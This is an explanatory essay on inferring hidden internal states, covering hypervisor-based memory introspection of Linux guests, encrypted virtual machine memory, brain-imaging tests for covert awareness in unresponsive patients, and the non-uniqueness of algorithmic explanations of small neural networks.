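In 2003, Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed using this access to catch intruders, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. They called this kind of inspection virtual machine introspection. A security program inside an operating system can monitor it in detail, but an intruder who takes over the system can disable the program. A program that monitors only network traffic is safer but has much less information. A program that works through the hypervisor, outside the guest, is well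 protected and can still inspect the system in detail.

The hypervisor supplies only bytes and register values, but the engineer wants to know facts such as which programs are running. Milenkoski, Kounev and colleagues (2013) explain in *On Benchmarking Intrusion Detection Systems in Virtualized Environments* that engineers call this the semantic gap. To interpret the bytes and register values, an inspector also needs information about the particular operating system, or in Sloman's terms, a mapping.

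### Listing the running programs

Linux keeps a record of every process, or running program. Each record contains the process's name, an identifying number and links to the neighbouring records, so the records form a chain. To read them, an inspector needs a profile, which gives the addresses of a few fixed starting points and the layout of each type of record. TinyVMI's *Quick Start with Linux Guest* gives these positions for one version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system:

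| Item in the process record | Bytes from the start of the record |
|---|---|
| Links to neighbouring records | 848 |
| Process number | 1,096 |
| Name | 1,536 |

Suppose the profile puts the first record at address 100,000 (real addresses are much larger). The links are then at 100,848. This is a virtual address, so the inspector has to translate it to find the right place in the memory chips. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the guest's own tables turn virtual addresses into what the guest treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor's tables turn those into actual physical addresses.

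Both sets of tables work with pages, which are blocks of memory that usually hold 4,096 bytes. Counting from zero, address 100,848 is byte 2,544 of page 24. One of the processor's registers holds the location of the guest's table, and the inspector might find there that page 24 corresponds to page 7 of the guest's supposed physical memory. The hypervisor's table might then show that this page 7 is page 212 of the real memory. The position within the page stays the same, so she reads from byte 2,544 of page 212. (The guest's real tables have several levels, but the principle is the same.)

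Suppose she finds the number 250,848 there. In Linux, this is the address of the links inside the next record, which are 848 bytes from its start, so the record starts at 250,000. Its process number must be at 251,096 and its name at 251,536. She translates both addresses in the same way. If the name consists of the bytes 115, 115, 104 and 100, they spell "sshd" in the standard code for text, which is the name of a program that accepts remote logins. She then follows the links at 250,848 to the third record, and continues until she returns to the first.

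Software does this automatically. The Volatility Foundation's *Linux Command Reference* describes a command that follows the same chain through a saved copy of a computer's memory. In its example, the first two processes listed are process 1, "init", and process 2, "kthreadd".

The hypervisor can pause the guest while the inspector reads, so nothing changes between the first record she reads and the last. It can also save the guest's complete state and restore it later, which gives her the second copy that the tester of Moore's sealed box needed.

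Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, also compared the inspector's view with what the guest reported. It got the guest's list of processes through the ordinary command and checked it against the records in memory. If the two conflicted, somebody had probably tampered with the guest. Neither source alone could have revealed the conflict, which supports the earlier suspicion that behaviour and physical inspection can reveal more together than separately. The inspector's list is still reliable only if the guest's data structures are.

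The list also leaves a lot out. It may show that a word processor is running, but not that the third paragraph of the open document is too long. To learn that, the inspector would need to know how the word processor lays out its own records, because each virtual machine in the stack requires its own mapping.

### The wrong layout

If a new version of the kernel adds an eight-byte item between the process number and the name, the name moves from byte 1,536 to byte 1,544. An inspector who uses the old layout still finds every record and every process number, but what she reads as each name begins with the eight bytes of the new item. If the new item comes before the links instead, she reads unrelated bytes as an address, and her search goes wrong at the first step.

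Knowing the version is not enough to prevent this. *AutoProfile* (Pagani and Balzarotti, 2021) gives a small example in which an option set when compiling the kernel determines whether a record includes the time a process started. The address of the process's name is 24 bytes into the record if the start time is included, and 16 bytes in if it isn't. An inspector who wrongly assumes the start time is absent will mistake it for the address and look for the name there.

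The definition of the real Linux process record contains more than 60 such optional parts. If 60 of them were independent, they would allow more than 10¹⁸ layouts. Linux also has an option that randomly shuffles the order of items in some records to defend against attackers.

In *A Study on the Evolution of Kernel Data Types*, Oliveri, Nemes and colleagues compared 2,298 profiles for Windows, macOS and Linux kernels from 2007 to 2024. The position of the process name in Linux changed 33 times. Commands that list processes by following links fail completely if they use the wrong positions, and so do other commands that depend on them. Positions can change for reasons unrelated to processes. For example, an option in Linux 4.14 added an item to a record used for checking locks, which prevent two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. Many other records contained the lock-checking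 record, directly or indirectly, so the option affected 1,451 types of record, including the process record.

A slightly wrong profile can still be useful. Only about 13 per cent of the Linux versions in the study, and fewer than 2 per cent of the Windows versions, changed the position of any item that inspectors commonly need. If the right profile is missing, Oliveri and colleagues suggest using positions from a closely related version. People who judge each other's feelings by their own also rely on resemblance, but they know much less about where it fails.

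### Working out the layout from the kernel's code

An inspector may have no profile, for example if the memory came from an unusual router. She then has only the bytes and must work out enough of the kernel's layout to interpret them, which the security blog lolcads (2024) calls the profile generation problem.

She can locate a field by searching for a value she already knows. The first process record in Linux always contains the name "swapper". If the record starts at address 100,000 and she finds that word at 101,536, the name must be 1,536 bytes into every process record. Pagani and Balzarotti point out that this works for only a few types of record, because most have no example with known contents at a known address.

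A more general method uses the kernel's instructions. The compiler discards the description of each record, but the instructions it produces must still read and write the right bytes. In Pagani and Balzarotti's example, a function in the source code gives a process its name. The compiled function writes to positions 12, 16 and 24 bytes after the start of the record, where it stores a group number, the start time and the address of the name. The inspector may not be able to tell from this function alone which position belongs to which item, so she looks at other functions that use the name and finds the position they have in common.

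Pagani and Balzarotti automated this. Their program, AutoProfile, first finds the kernel's compressed list of functions and decodes it by running the kernel's decoding function in an emulator. It then identifies the kernel's version and analyses the public source code for that version to determine which functions use which items. Finally, it examines the same functions in the saved memory to find the items' positions. The inspection tool they used needed between 234 and 239 such items, depending on the kernel.

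The program was tried on kernels from an Android device, a Raspberry Pi, a network router system and an old version of Ubuntu, and on a Debian kernel with shuffled records. Its profiles were good enough for several kinds of analysis, including listing the running processes and open files.

Earlier tools needed more information than AutoProfile. Cohen and Socala's tool calculates the layout on the computer under investigation, but Pagani and Balzarotti note that it requires the list of options used to compile the kernel. They also describe *Origen*, which finds positions from instructions as AutoProfile does, but has to observe a similar running kernel.

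AutoProfile does part of the work of decompiling, which Sloman considered very hard. It succeeds partly because the kernel has to find its own records, so its instructions contain the positions the inspector wants. But the instructions alone would show only that some function writes to byte 24 of some record. The source code identifies the record as a description of a process and the item at byte 24 as the process's name. An inspector without the source code would have to work out those meanings another way, as she did when she searched the mail server for a game of chess.

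### What the design supplies

An inspector can list every process on a server, even though a process is remote from the hardware in just the way that worried Sloman. Messy implementation is therefore not enough to make physical inspection fail.

The inspector succeeds because the design supplies the mapping. Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to their microprocessor, but the methods they were testing didn't use its design. Few of the people who inspect Linux kernels wrote any part of them, so this case also supports Sloman's later wording, which exempts anyone with access to the design.

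An inspector may know the design from a complete profile, from the source code and the list of options, or from the source code alone. She can recover the list of processes in all three cases, but each takes more work than the one before.

### Encrypted memory

A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company may not want the company's hypervisor to read its patients' records. The processor maker AMD offers a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization to prevent this. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026) describe how it works in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*. A security processor inside the main chip creates a separate key for each guest. The memory controller, which handles traffic between the processor and the memory chips, uses that key to encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The guest's programs run normally without being rewritten.

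An inspector who reads the memory chips now finds only ciphertext, except in any pages the guest has shared. She may know that a process's name is 1,536 bytes into its record, but the bytes there no longer spell "sshd". The hypervisor cannot read the plain text either. Looking for common values can break a cipher that replaces one letter with another, but it will not break this encryption, because modern ciphers scramble whole blocks of data together.

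The states still exist unencrypted inside the processor, which needs the actual numbers to add or compare them. The memory controller does the encrypting, so data on the processor's side of it are unencrypted. This includes data in the registers and in the caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. In the first version of AMD's system, the hypervisor could read a guest's registers whenever the guest stopped and handed over control. A later version encrypts the saved registers at that point.

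Weerasena and colleagues' definition of the aim recalls Moore's indistinguishable states. If two guests start in the same state and receive the same inputs but do different computations inside, the hypervisor should not be able to distinguish them. They checked a mathematical model of AMD's design against requirements of this kind. Actual chips and their software may fall short of the design, and Weerasena and colleagues mention that tests by Google found critical vulnerabilities in AMD's system.

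Some evidence remains available when a guest's memory is encrypted. The hypervisor still controls when the guest runs and can pause it or shut it down, and anyone who exchanges messages with the guest can try to infer its states from its replies. The guest's owner can also allow debugging, which makes the protected memory readable.

Encrypting the memory slows the guest somewhat but does not otherwise change its processes or behaviour. Someone inspecting the memory chips can therefore fail even with a perfect profile, because the key she needs is in another part of the machine.

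## Patients who follow commands without moving

Doctors have to judge whether patients with severe brain injuries are aware of their surroundings, though nobody has a profile of the human brain like the ones engineers use to find running programs in a computer's memory. A patient in a coma doesn't open her eyes, while one in a vegetative state is awake for part of the day but shows no sign of noticing anything.

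The usual examination relies on behaviour. A doctor asks the patient to squeeze a hand or wiggle her toes, and if she does, she has understood the request. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) points out that if she doesn't, the fault may lie at any step between hearing the words and moving the muscles. An intention that never reaches the muscles is a control state without visible output, and it may be detectable only by looking inside the brain.

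### Imagining tennis in a scanner

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state five months after a road accident. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which parts of the brain are working harder. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds at a time and, at other times, walking through her home, with rests in between.

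During the tennis periods, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which people use when they imagine coordinated movements. When she was asked to imagine walking through her home, it rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, which is often active when people find their way around real or imaginary places, and in two other regions. Twelve healthy volunteers followed the same instructions, and her activity was statistically indistinguishable from theirs.

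Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically, without any awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, replied that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in regions that process words. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until the cue to rest, and occurred in the regions that people use for the two imagery tasks. They also ran a test that Greenberg had proposed, in which a healthy volunteer in the scanner heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" with no instruction to imagine anything. The volunteer showed no sustained activity in any of those regions.

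The length of the response is good evidence that it was not a simple reaction to a word, but a single volunteer is a weak control, and the volunteer heard different sentences from those the patient heard. A stronger test would be to give the full instructions to people who are almost certainly unconscious, such as volunteers under a general anaesthetic.

Nachev and Husain held that brain activity is not sufficient evidence of a mental act until somebody shows that the activity cannot occur without the act. Owen and colleagues objected that showing this would take an infinite number of experiments, and they were right to reject the demand. Moore's theorem about finite tests implies that nobody could meet such a standard even for a sealed box with one state.

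A later experiment is harder to explain as a reaction to words. Discover's *41 scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains* describes a man who had made no intelligible response in the five years since a traffic accident. Owen's team asked him questions, such as whether he had a brother, and told him to imagine walking round his house for yes and playing tennis for no. He answered. The instructions mentioned both scenes and the question mentioned neither, so the words alone could not determine which scene he imagined.

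### A study at six centres

Patients with cognitive motor dissociation don't respond to commands at the bedside but do respond in a brain recording. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues looked for the condition in 353 adults at six centres in several countries (*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, 2024). The centres collected the data between 2006 and 2023. Some patients were in intensive care, while others lived in nursing homes or with their families.

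Trained staff first examined each patient with a standard behavioural scale. Within seven days, the patient also had an fMRI scan, an electroencephalogram (EEG), or both. An EEG records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The tasks during these tests included imagining playing tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to open and close it.

For fMRI, the centres looked for activity above a fixed statistical threshold in regions they had chosen beforehand. For EEG, some compared the strength of the brain waves at each electrode and others used a machine learning algorithm. Software made most of these decisions, to keep people's hopes for a patient from affecting the result. A patient counted as following commands if either method gave a positive result on any task.

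| Diagnosis from behaviour | Patients | Positive on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible response to commands | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Recovered beyond this level | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60, or 25 per cent, responded in a scan or recording. The bottom two rows contain 112 patients who had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside. The tests missed 69 of them, or 62 per cent. When the centres had tried their methods on small groups of healthy people, they had detected responses in 70 to 100 per cent.

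Bodien and colleagues give several reasons for the misses. A patient has to keep up the imagery for minutes, which probably takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once. The centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Patients with these injuries also vary from hour to hour, so someone who responded on Monday might be unable to on Tuesday.

The 25 per cent figure describes the patients studied, not all such patients. Participants with old injuries had survived long enough to take part and had access to a research hospital, and the share with positive results ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres. The share also depended on how many tests a patient had. Of those who had both fMRI and EEG, 46 per cent were positive on at least one, compared with 18 per cent of those who had only fMRI and 13 per cent of those who had only EEG.

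More worryingly, the two methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that the tests measure different things. False positives would also reduce the agreement. If each method had an independent 5 per cent false positive rate, about 16 of the 241 patients would have tested positive even if none could follow a command, which is well below the 60 who did but not negligible.

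### Inferring a mental state from brain activity

Neuroscientists often infer a mental process from activity in a brain region without having asked participants to carry out that process. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference. For example, researchers scanned people who were punishing cheats in an economic game, saw activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, and concluded that doing so is rewarding. The conclusion would follow if the striatum were active only during reward. Activity in a region is weak evidence for any one process if many processes activate it.

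Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to measure how weak an inference from brain activity to a mental process can be. He chose a region close to Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5 per cent. Suppose that, before seeing a scan, a researcher thinks it equally likely that the person is using language or not. Bayes' rule gives the probability of language once she has seen the region active:

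(0.5 × 0.191) / (0.5 × 0.191 + 0.5 × 0.085) = 0.69

The scan has raised her estimate from 50 to 69 per cent. Poldrack notes that this counts as weak evidence by the usual convention. The result also depends heavily on her initial estimate. The same activity would raise an estimate of 10 per cent only to 20, and an estimate of 90 per cent to 95.

Poldrack suggests that researchers can improve such inferences by looking at a smaller region, which tends to be more selective, or by choosing a task that makes the process likely. He also points out that behavioural evidence has the same weakness.

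### What the instructions add

Owen's team also inferred a mental process from an active brain region, but they had chosen the process and when it should occur. They only had to decide whether the patient was doing what they had asked, rather than work out which of many possible thoughts the patient was having.

Because researchers choose when to give the instructions, they can also repeat the test. Activity in the supplementary motor area at one moment might mean that a patient is imagining a movement or trying to shift her leg. If that activity keeps starting after the tennis instruction and stopping at the instruction to rest, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Poldrack's region was 2.26 times as likely to be active during language as otherwise, so ten independent observations of that strength would multiply the odds by about 3,500.

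The patient turns an intention, which nobody knows how to find directly, into half a minute of activity in a part of the brain large enough for a scanner to detect. So the experimenters do not need to know how her brain stores the instruction or how her nerve cells represent a tennis racket. A programmer who has lost a program's documentation can do something similar by making the program switch a light on and off.

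The mapping from brain activity to imagery comes from healthy volunteers, who can say afterwards whether they did as the researchers asked. Researchers can apply it to a patient without having a design for either brain, because the patient's brain developed in much the same way as the volunteers'. The mapping may fit badly where an injury has damaged or reorganised the brain. It is then like a profile for a closely related version of Linux, except that no one can compare the two versions of the brain to see what has moved.

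### Newer tests and false alarms

Recent tests use cheaper equipment that staff can bring to the bedside. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (2025) describes measuring blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. The researchers asked people to move their tongues, and detected a response in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 unresponsive patients. Those eight patients were more likely than the others to start following commands within a week, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

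In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), du Bois, Korik and colleagues repeated EEG tests over several sessions and gave patients feedback. Levante-EMV's *Una nueva tecnología detecta consciencia oculta en pacientes que no responden* (2026) reports that 73.8 per cent of the patients could reliably change their brain activity by imagining movements. This figure can't be compared with Bodien's 25 per cent because some of du Bois's patients had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person fully aware but almost completely paralysed.

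In October 2026, a team led by the neurologist Jan Claassen published a test that let intensive-care patients hear the effect of their own efforts. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) describes how a computer turned their brain waves into changes in a beeping tone. Patients had to speed up the beeps by trying to open and close the right hand, and slow them down by no longer trying. Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026) reports that 13 of 41 patients succeeded, including all eight who had shown signs of following commands on a separate test. Four of the 13 regained consciousness before leaving hospital, compared with one of the other 28. If success on the test were unrelated to recovery, a difference at least this large in favour of the 13 would occur about 3% of the time.

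EEG results call for caution because some methods for detecting command-following give false alarms. In the November 2026 preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues rebuilt ten published methods and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was a false alarm. Seven methods gave false alarms for 0 to 6.9 per cent of patients, and the other three for 14, 22 and 23 per cent. Those three also gave positive results for 12 to 27 per cent of patients who were in a coma 24 hours after cardiac arrest.

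One method involves asking the patient to attend to touches, then making ten guesses about which touch she is attending to. Each guess has a one-in-eight chance of being right by chance, and she counts as positive if at least three are correct. Random guessing passes this test about 12 per cent of the time, and repeating the test makes a false positive more likely. In a group of 639 patients, 14 per cent had a false positive on one run and 63 per cent had at least one across seven runs.

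The method with the highest false-alarm rate compares the strength of brain waves in two conditions. It treats several measurements taken during one command as if they were independent, so it overstates the evidence, just as my calculation of 3,500 to 1 would if the ten observations amounted to only two or three independent ones. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.8 per cent in new patients. The corrected method still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. It detected few patients when the comparison was between imagining moving the left hand and imagining moving the right, so a positive result may show only that the patient is engaged in the task.

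The third method is the rule that du Bois and colleagues used to decide who should go on to training. Gorenshtein and colleagues tested a version written from the published description. Its false-alarm rate fell from 22 to 2.3 per cent when patients also had to pass a check against chance that du Bois and colleagues report. But a second version written from the same description gave very different results, so these figures may not apply to the original software. Gorenshtein and colleagues say their results do not show that any patient in the original studies was a false positive.

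The centres in Bodien and colleagues' study had tried out the brain-wave comparison beforehand, among other methods. Their overall false-alarm rate for EEG was probably well below 23 per cent, because only 13 per cent of the patients who had EEG alone tested positive. Some of those positives may still have been false alarms.

### Positive and negative results

Doctors can also use Bayes' rule to work out how much one of these tests should change their estimate. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient can follow commands. The test detects 38 per cent of patients who can, as it did among Bodien's visibly responsive patients, and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those who can't. A positive result raises the chance from 30 to 77 per cent, but a negative one lowers it only to 22 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 23 per cent, a positive result raises the chance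 only to 41 per cent.

A negative result is hard to interpret because it has many possible causes. The patient may be unaware, but she may also be deaf, asleep, confused by the instructions or too tired to keep going. She may also understand the instruction to imagine playing tennis and choose not to follow it. The test cannot distinguish refusal from inability, and researchers who take readings from artificial networks cannot assume cooperation either.

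A convincing positive result indicates that the patient heard the words, understood them, remembered what to do and kept doing it until the next instruction. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* (2019) distinguishes such patients from others whose brains process speech but who give no evidence of doing so consciously. Doctors accept a hand squeezed on command as a sign of awareness, and it would be odd to reject the same evidence because an electrode recorded it, though someone could still maintain that the first group follow instructions without any experience.

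The result does not show whether she is in pain, what she remembers of the accident or whether she wants to go on living. *Can she hear me?* (2026) discusses what such patients experience and whether they suffer. Yes-or-no answers might settle some of this if she can give them reliably and somebody thinks of the right questions.

### How far this answers scepticism

These patients support Sloman's distrust of behaviour. In Bodien and colleagues' study, one in four patients seemed able to follow commands even though trained staff had found no sign of this in a careful bedside examination. The error came from treating missing behaviour as evidence of a missing state. Behaviour can also seem to be missing because nobody has looked closely enough, since a computer analysing video can detect facial movements too small for a doctor to notice.

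His pessimism about physical inspection is less well supported, because researchers have detected one inner state in human brains, which nobody designed or can decompile. They tested only whether a patient was carrying out one of two or three instructions.

They also may not have inspected her at all in Sloman's sense. The man who answered questions by imagining his house used his brain activity as other people use their voices, and the patients in Claassen's study used theirs to change a sound. In both cases the equipment gave the patient a new output, which the researchers interpreted much as they would a nod. No one has shown that a scanner could find the same intention in a patient who was not trying to reveal it.

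The researchers calibrated their tests on volunteers and believed what the volunteers told them, so the results can't settle the matter for a philosopher who doubts that anyone else has a mind. For people who accept such reports, as most do, the remaining doubt about a patient comes from false alarms, missed responses and the effects of brain damage, and better experiments can reduce the doubt from all three.

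## Small neural networks with every explanation listed

An artificial neural network is much easier to inspect than a patient's brain. A brain scan requires the patient's cooperation and shows only which regions are working harder. Someone who has a network's files can exactly record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. She can also overwrite any of them to see what changes, and restart the network as often as she likes. But a trained network doesn't come with a program she can consult to learn how it works.

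In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with this much access could always find out which algorithm a network runs. They used networks so small that a computer could list the possible explanations and check them one by one.

### A network that computes exclusive-or

Méloux and colleagues trained one of the networks to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and an output neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and its activation depends on the total. They trained the network on the four possible pairs of inputs until its output was almost exactly right.

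There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR), checks that the inputs are not both 1 (NAND), and outputs 1 if both are true. Another checks whether the inputs match and reverses the answer. To explain the network, the inspector has to say which algorithm it runs and which neurons carry out each step.

A researcher can begin by looking for a circuit, a set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. She removes the rest of the network and checks whether the circuit still gives the right answers. A circuit that never makes a mistake counts as perfect. To interpret each neuron in the circuit, she chooses a threshold, treats activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and looks for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that produces these values from those of the preceding neurons.

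A researcher can also start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that hold its intermediate results. She tests a guess with an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. For example, the algorithm that combines OR and NAND outputs 1 only when both are 1. On the input 1, 1, NAND is 0, so the output is 0. On 1, 0, NAND is 1. If she runs the algorithm on 1, 1 but uses the NAND value from 1, 0, then OR and NAND are both 1 and the output changes to 1.

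She then does the same to the network. She runs it on 1, 0 and records the activation of the neuron that she thinks holds NAND. She runs it again on 1, 1, but overwrites that neuron's activation with the recorded value. If the output changes to 1, it matches the algorithm's. The four possible inputs give 16 such pairs of runs, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A neuron whose activation tracked NAND but had no effect on the output would fail some of these tests.

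The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

### How many explanations passed

The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, sets of connections to consider. Méloux and colleagues found that 85 of these circuits were perfect. The perfect circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. When the researchers started with algorithms instead, they tried only two. Both fitted, and in total they found 159 ways to map them onto the network, all with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.

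Another network with the same layout had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. This time Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and NOT and are short enough for the network's three steps. Four fitted perfectly.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons in each middle layer, the search that began with circuits found a median of 38 explanations, and the one that began with algorithms found a median of 8. With five neurons in each layer, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The true numbers are higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits and did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

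Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but adding more gates made no clear difference.

Méloux and colleagues trained a large network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search it completely, so they searched its last few layers and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when attached to the unchanged earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. Earlier papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which implies that there is only one.

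### Two explanations of one circuit

One of the 59 circuits has four neurons between the inputs and the output. Call the two in the first layer P and Q, and the two in the second layer R and S. The thresholds that Méloux and colleagues list for this circuit show how the activations depend on the inputs:

| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | high | high | middle | middle | 0 |
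| One of each | middle | middle | low | high | 1 |
| Both 1 | low | low | high | low | 0 |

Each of the four neurons has three levels of activation, so the inspector can put its threshold in either of two places. Different choices lead to different explanations, including these two:

| Neuron | "Match" explanation | "Mismatch" explanation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 only if both inputs are 0 |
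| Q | 1 only if both inputs are 0 | 1 unless both inputs are 1 |
| R | 1 if the inputs match | 1 only if both inputs are 1 |
| S | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 if the inputs differ |
| Output | reverses R | copies S |

The two explanations differ on every neuron. The output does not depend on S under the match explanation, or on R under the mismatch explanation. Yet both give the correct answer for all four inputs, and in both, a logic gate correctly relates each neuron to the ones before it.

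Méloux and colleagues list 24 explanations of this circuit, from six ways of placing the thresholds and four choices of gates for each. The four choices differ only for combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. For example, if R is 1 when the inputs match and S is 1 when they differ, R and S are never both 1. The output neuron might then be reversing R or copying S, and we cannot tell which from ordinary inputs.

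An intervention could test the match and mismatch explanations. Suppose the inspector runs the circuit on the input 1, 0 and overwrites R with its activation for 1, 1. The output should change to 0 if the match explanation is right and stay at 1 if the mismatch explanation is right, so she can reject at least one of them. She might reject both, because the output neuron adds up what it receives from R and S and may depend on each.

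The search that began with circuits did not test interchange interventions, so its enormous totals exaggerate how much would remain uncertain after unlimited intervention. The 159 results from the other search are better evidence of that uncertainty, because they passed every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a justification for any part left out.

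The disagreement is also about the algorithm, not the circuit's present state. Whichever explanation is right, a low activation in P means that both inputs are 1, which anyone can check by running the circuit on all four inputs. An inspector who wants only a yes-or-no reading, as researchers often do with large models, may not need to know the algorithm.

### Any algorithm fits if the mapping is free

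These explanations all use simple mappings that apply thresholds to individual neurons. In larger networks, one piece of information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates and look for the algorithm's variables there. The conversion has to be reversible so that they can overwrite a coordinate and convert the result back into activations. It is usually linear, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

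Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible conversion is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that the network loses no information about the input.
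- In every layer, some activations must lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network must solve the task.

The proof constructs the mapping one layer at a time. Because the inputs can be listed, so can the activations they produce in each layer. There are too many real numbers to list, which leaves room to convert the activations into coordinates that each identify the input on their own. Each variable in the algorithm is then represented by one coordinate. To read a variable, the inspector works out the input from its coordinate and calculates what the algorithm would do with that input.

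Suppose one coordinate stands for OR and another for NAND, and an experimenter copies the NAND coordinate from a run on 1, 0 into a run on 1, 1. The two coordinates now indicate different inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run. The mapping must convert this mixture back into activations, and because the mixture never arises naturally, whoever constructs the mapping can choose which ones. The algorithm would give 1 here, so they choose activations that make the rest of the network give 1. They cannot run out of suitable activations, because very small changes to the activations do not change the network's answer. Each answer therefore has more suitable activations than any list could hold, while the mixtures can all be listed.

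The network therefore passes every test, even if it never computes OR or NAND, because the mapping computes the algorithm's answer itself and then chooses a network state that produces it.

A mapping that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings of different complexity. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to determine whether the pairs matched, meaning that both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. With linear mappings, algorithms that compare the items in a pair fitted the early layers much better than the third, which might suggest that the network compared the items in its early layers. With a more powerful mapping, itself a neural network, the same algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. The powerful mapping also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with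 random weights. It could not fit every algorithm, since one that simply copied the first item stayed at about 50 per cent.

The Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then chooses the other name. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, ever learned to choose the correct name. But with a powerful mapping, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy.

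The theorem does not cover this experiment, because an untrained model does not solve the task. But the model still retains information about its input, and some activations still lead to each name, which is apparently all a powerful mapping needs. A perfect score therefore shows very little about what a model does unless something limits the mapping.

### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already raised a similar problem. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) recounts his argument that every ordinary physical object goes through the steps of every finite automaton without inputs or outputs.

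If Moore's four-state machine starts in state 1 and receives only 0s, it moves to state 4, then state 2, then back to state 1. If a rock's atoms are never arranged in exactly the same way twice, somebody can label their arrangement at noon "state 1", the arrangement a second later "state 4", and the next two "state 2" and "state 1". Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the same states as the machine, and other labels would make it match any other automaton.

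David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also support counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a natural reply and adds that computers are useful only because they are reliable in this way. If Moore's machine had received a 1 at noon, it would have moved to state 3. The rock has no equivalent, because its labels cover only what actually happened.

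This reply rules out the rock but does not answer Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because their mapping supports the counterfactuals. It covers every input the network could receive, and every interchange intervention has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that people expected causal and counterfactual conditions to prevent trivial implementations, but accepts that they do not if the mapping is completely unconstrained. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) excludes the rock in another way, by requiring independent outputs in response to different inputs. That condition would not help here either, because it concerns a system's outputs and all the rival algorithms produce the same ones.

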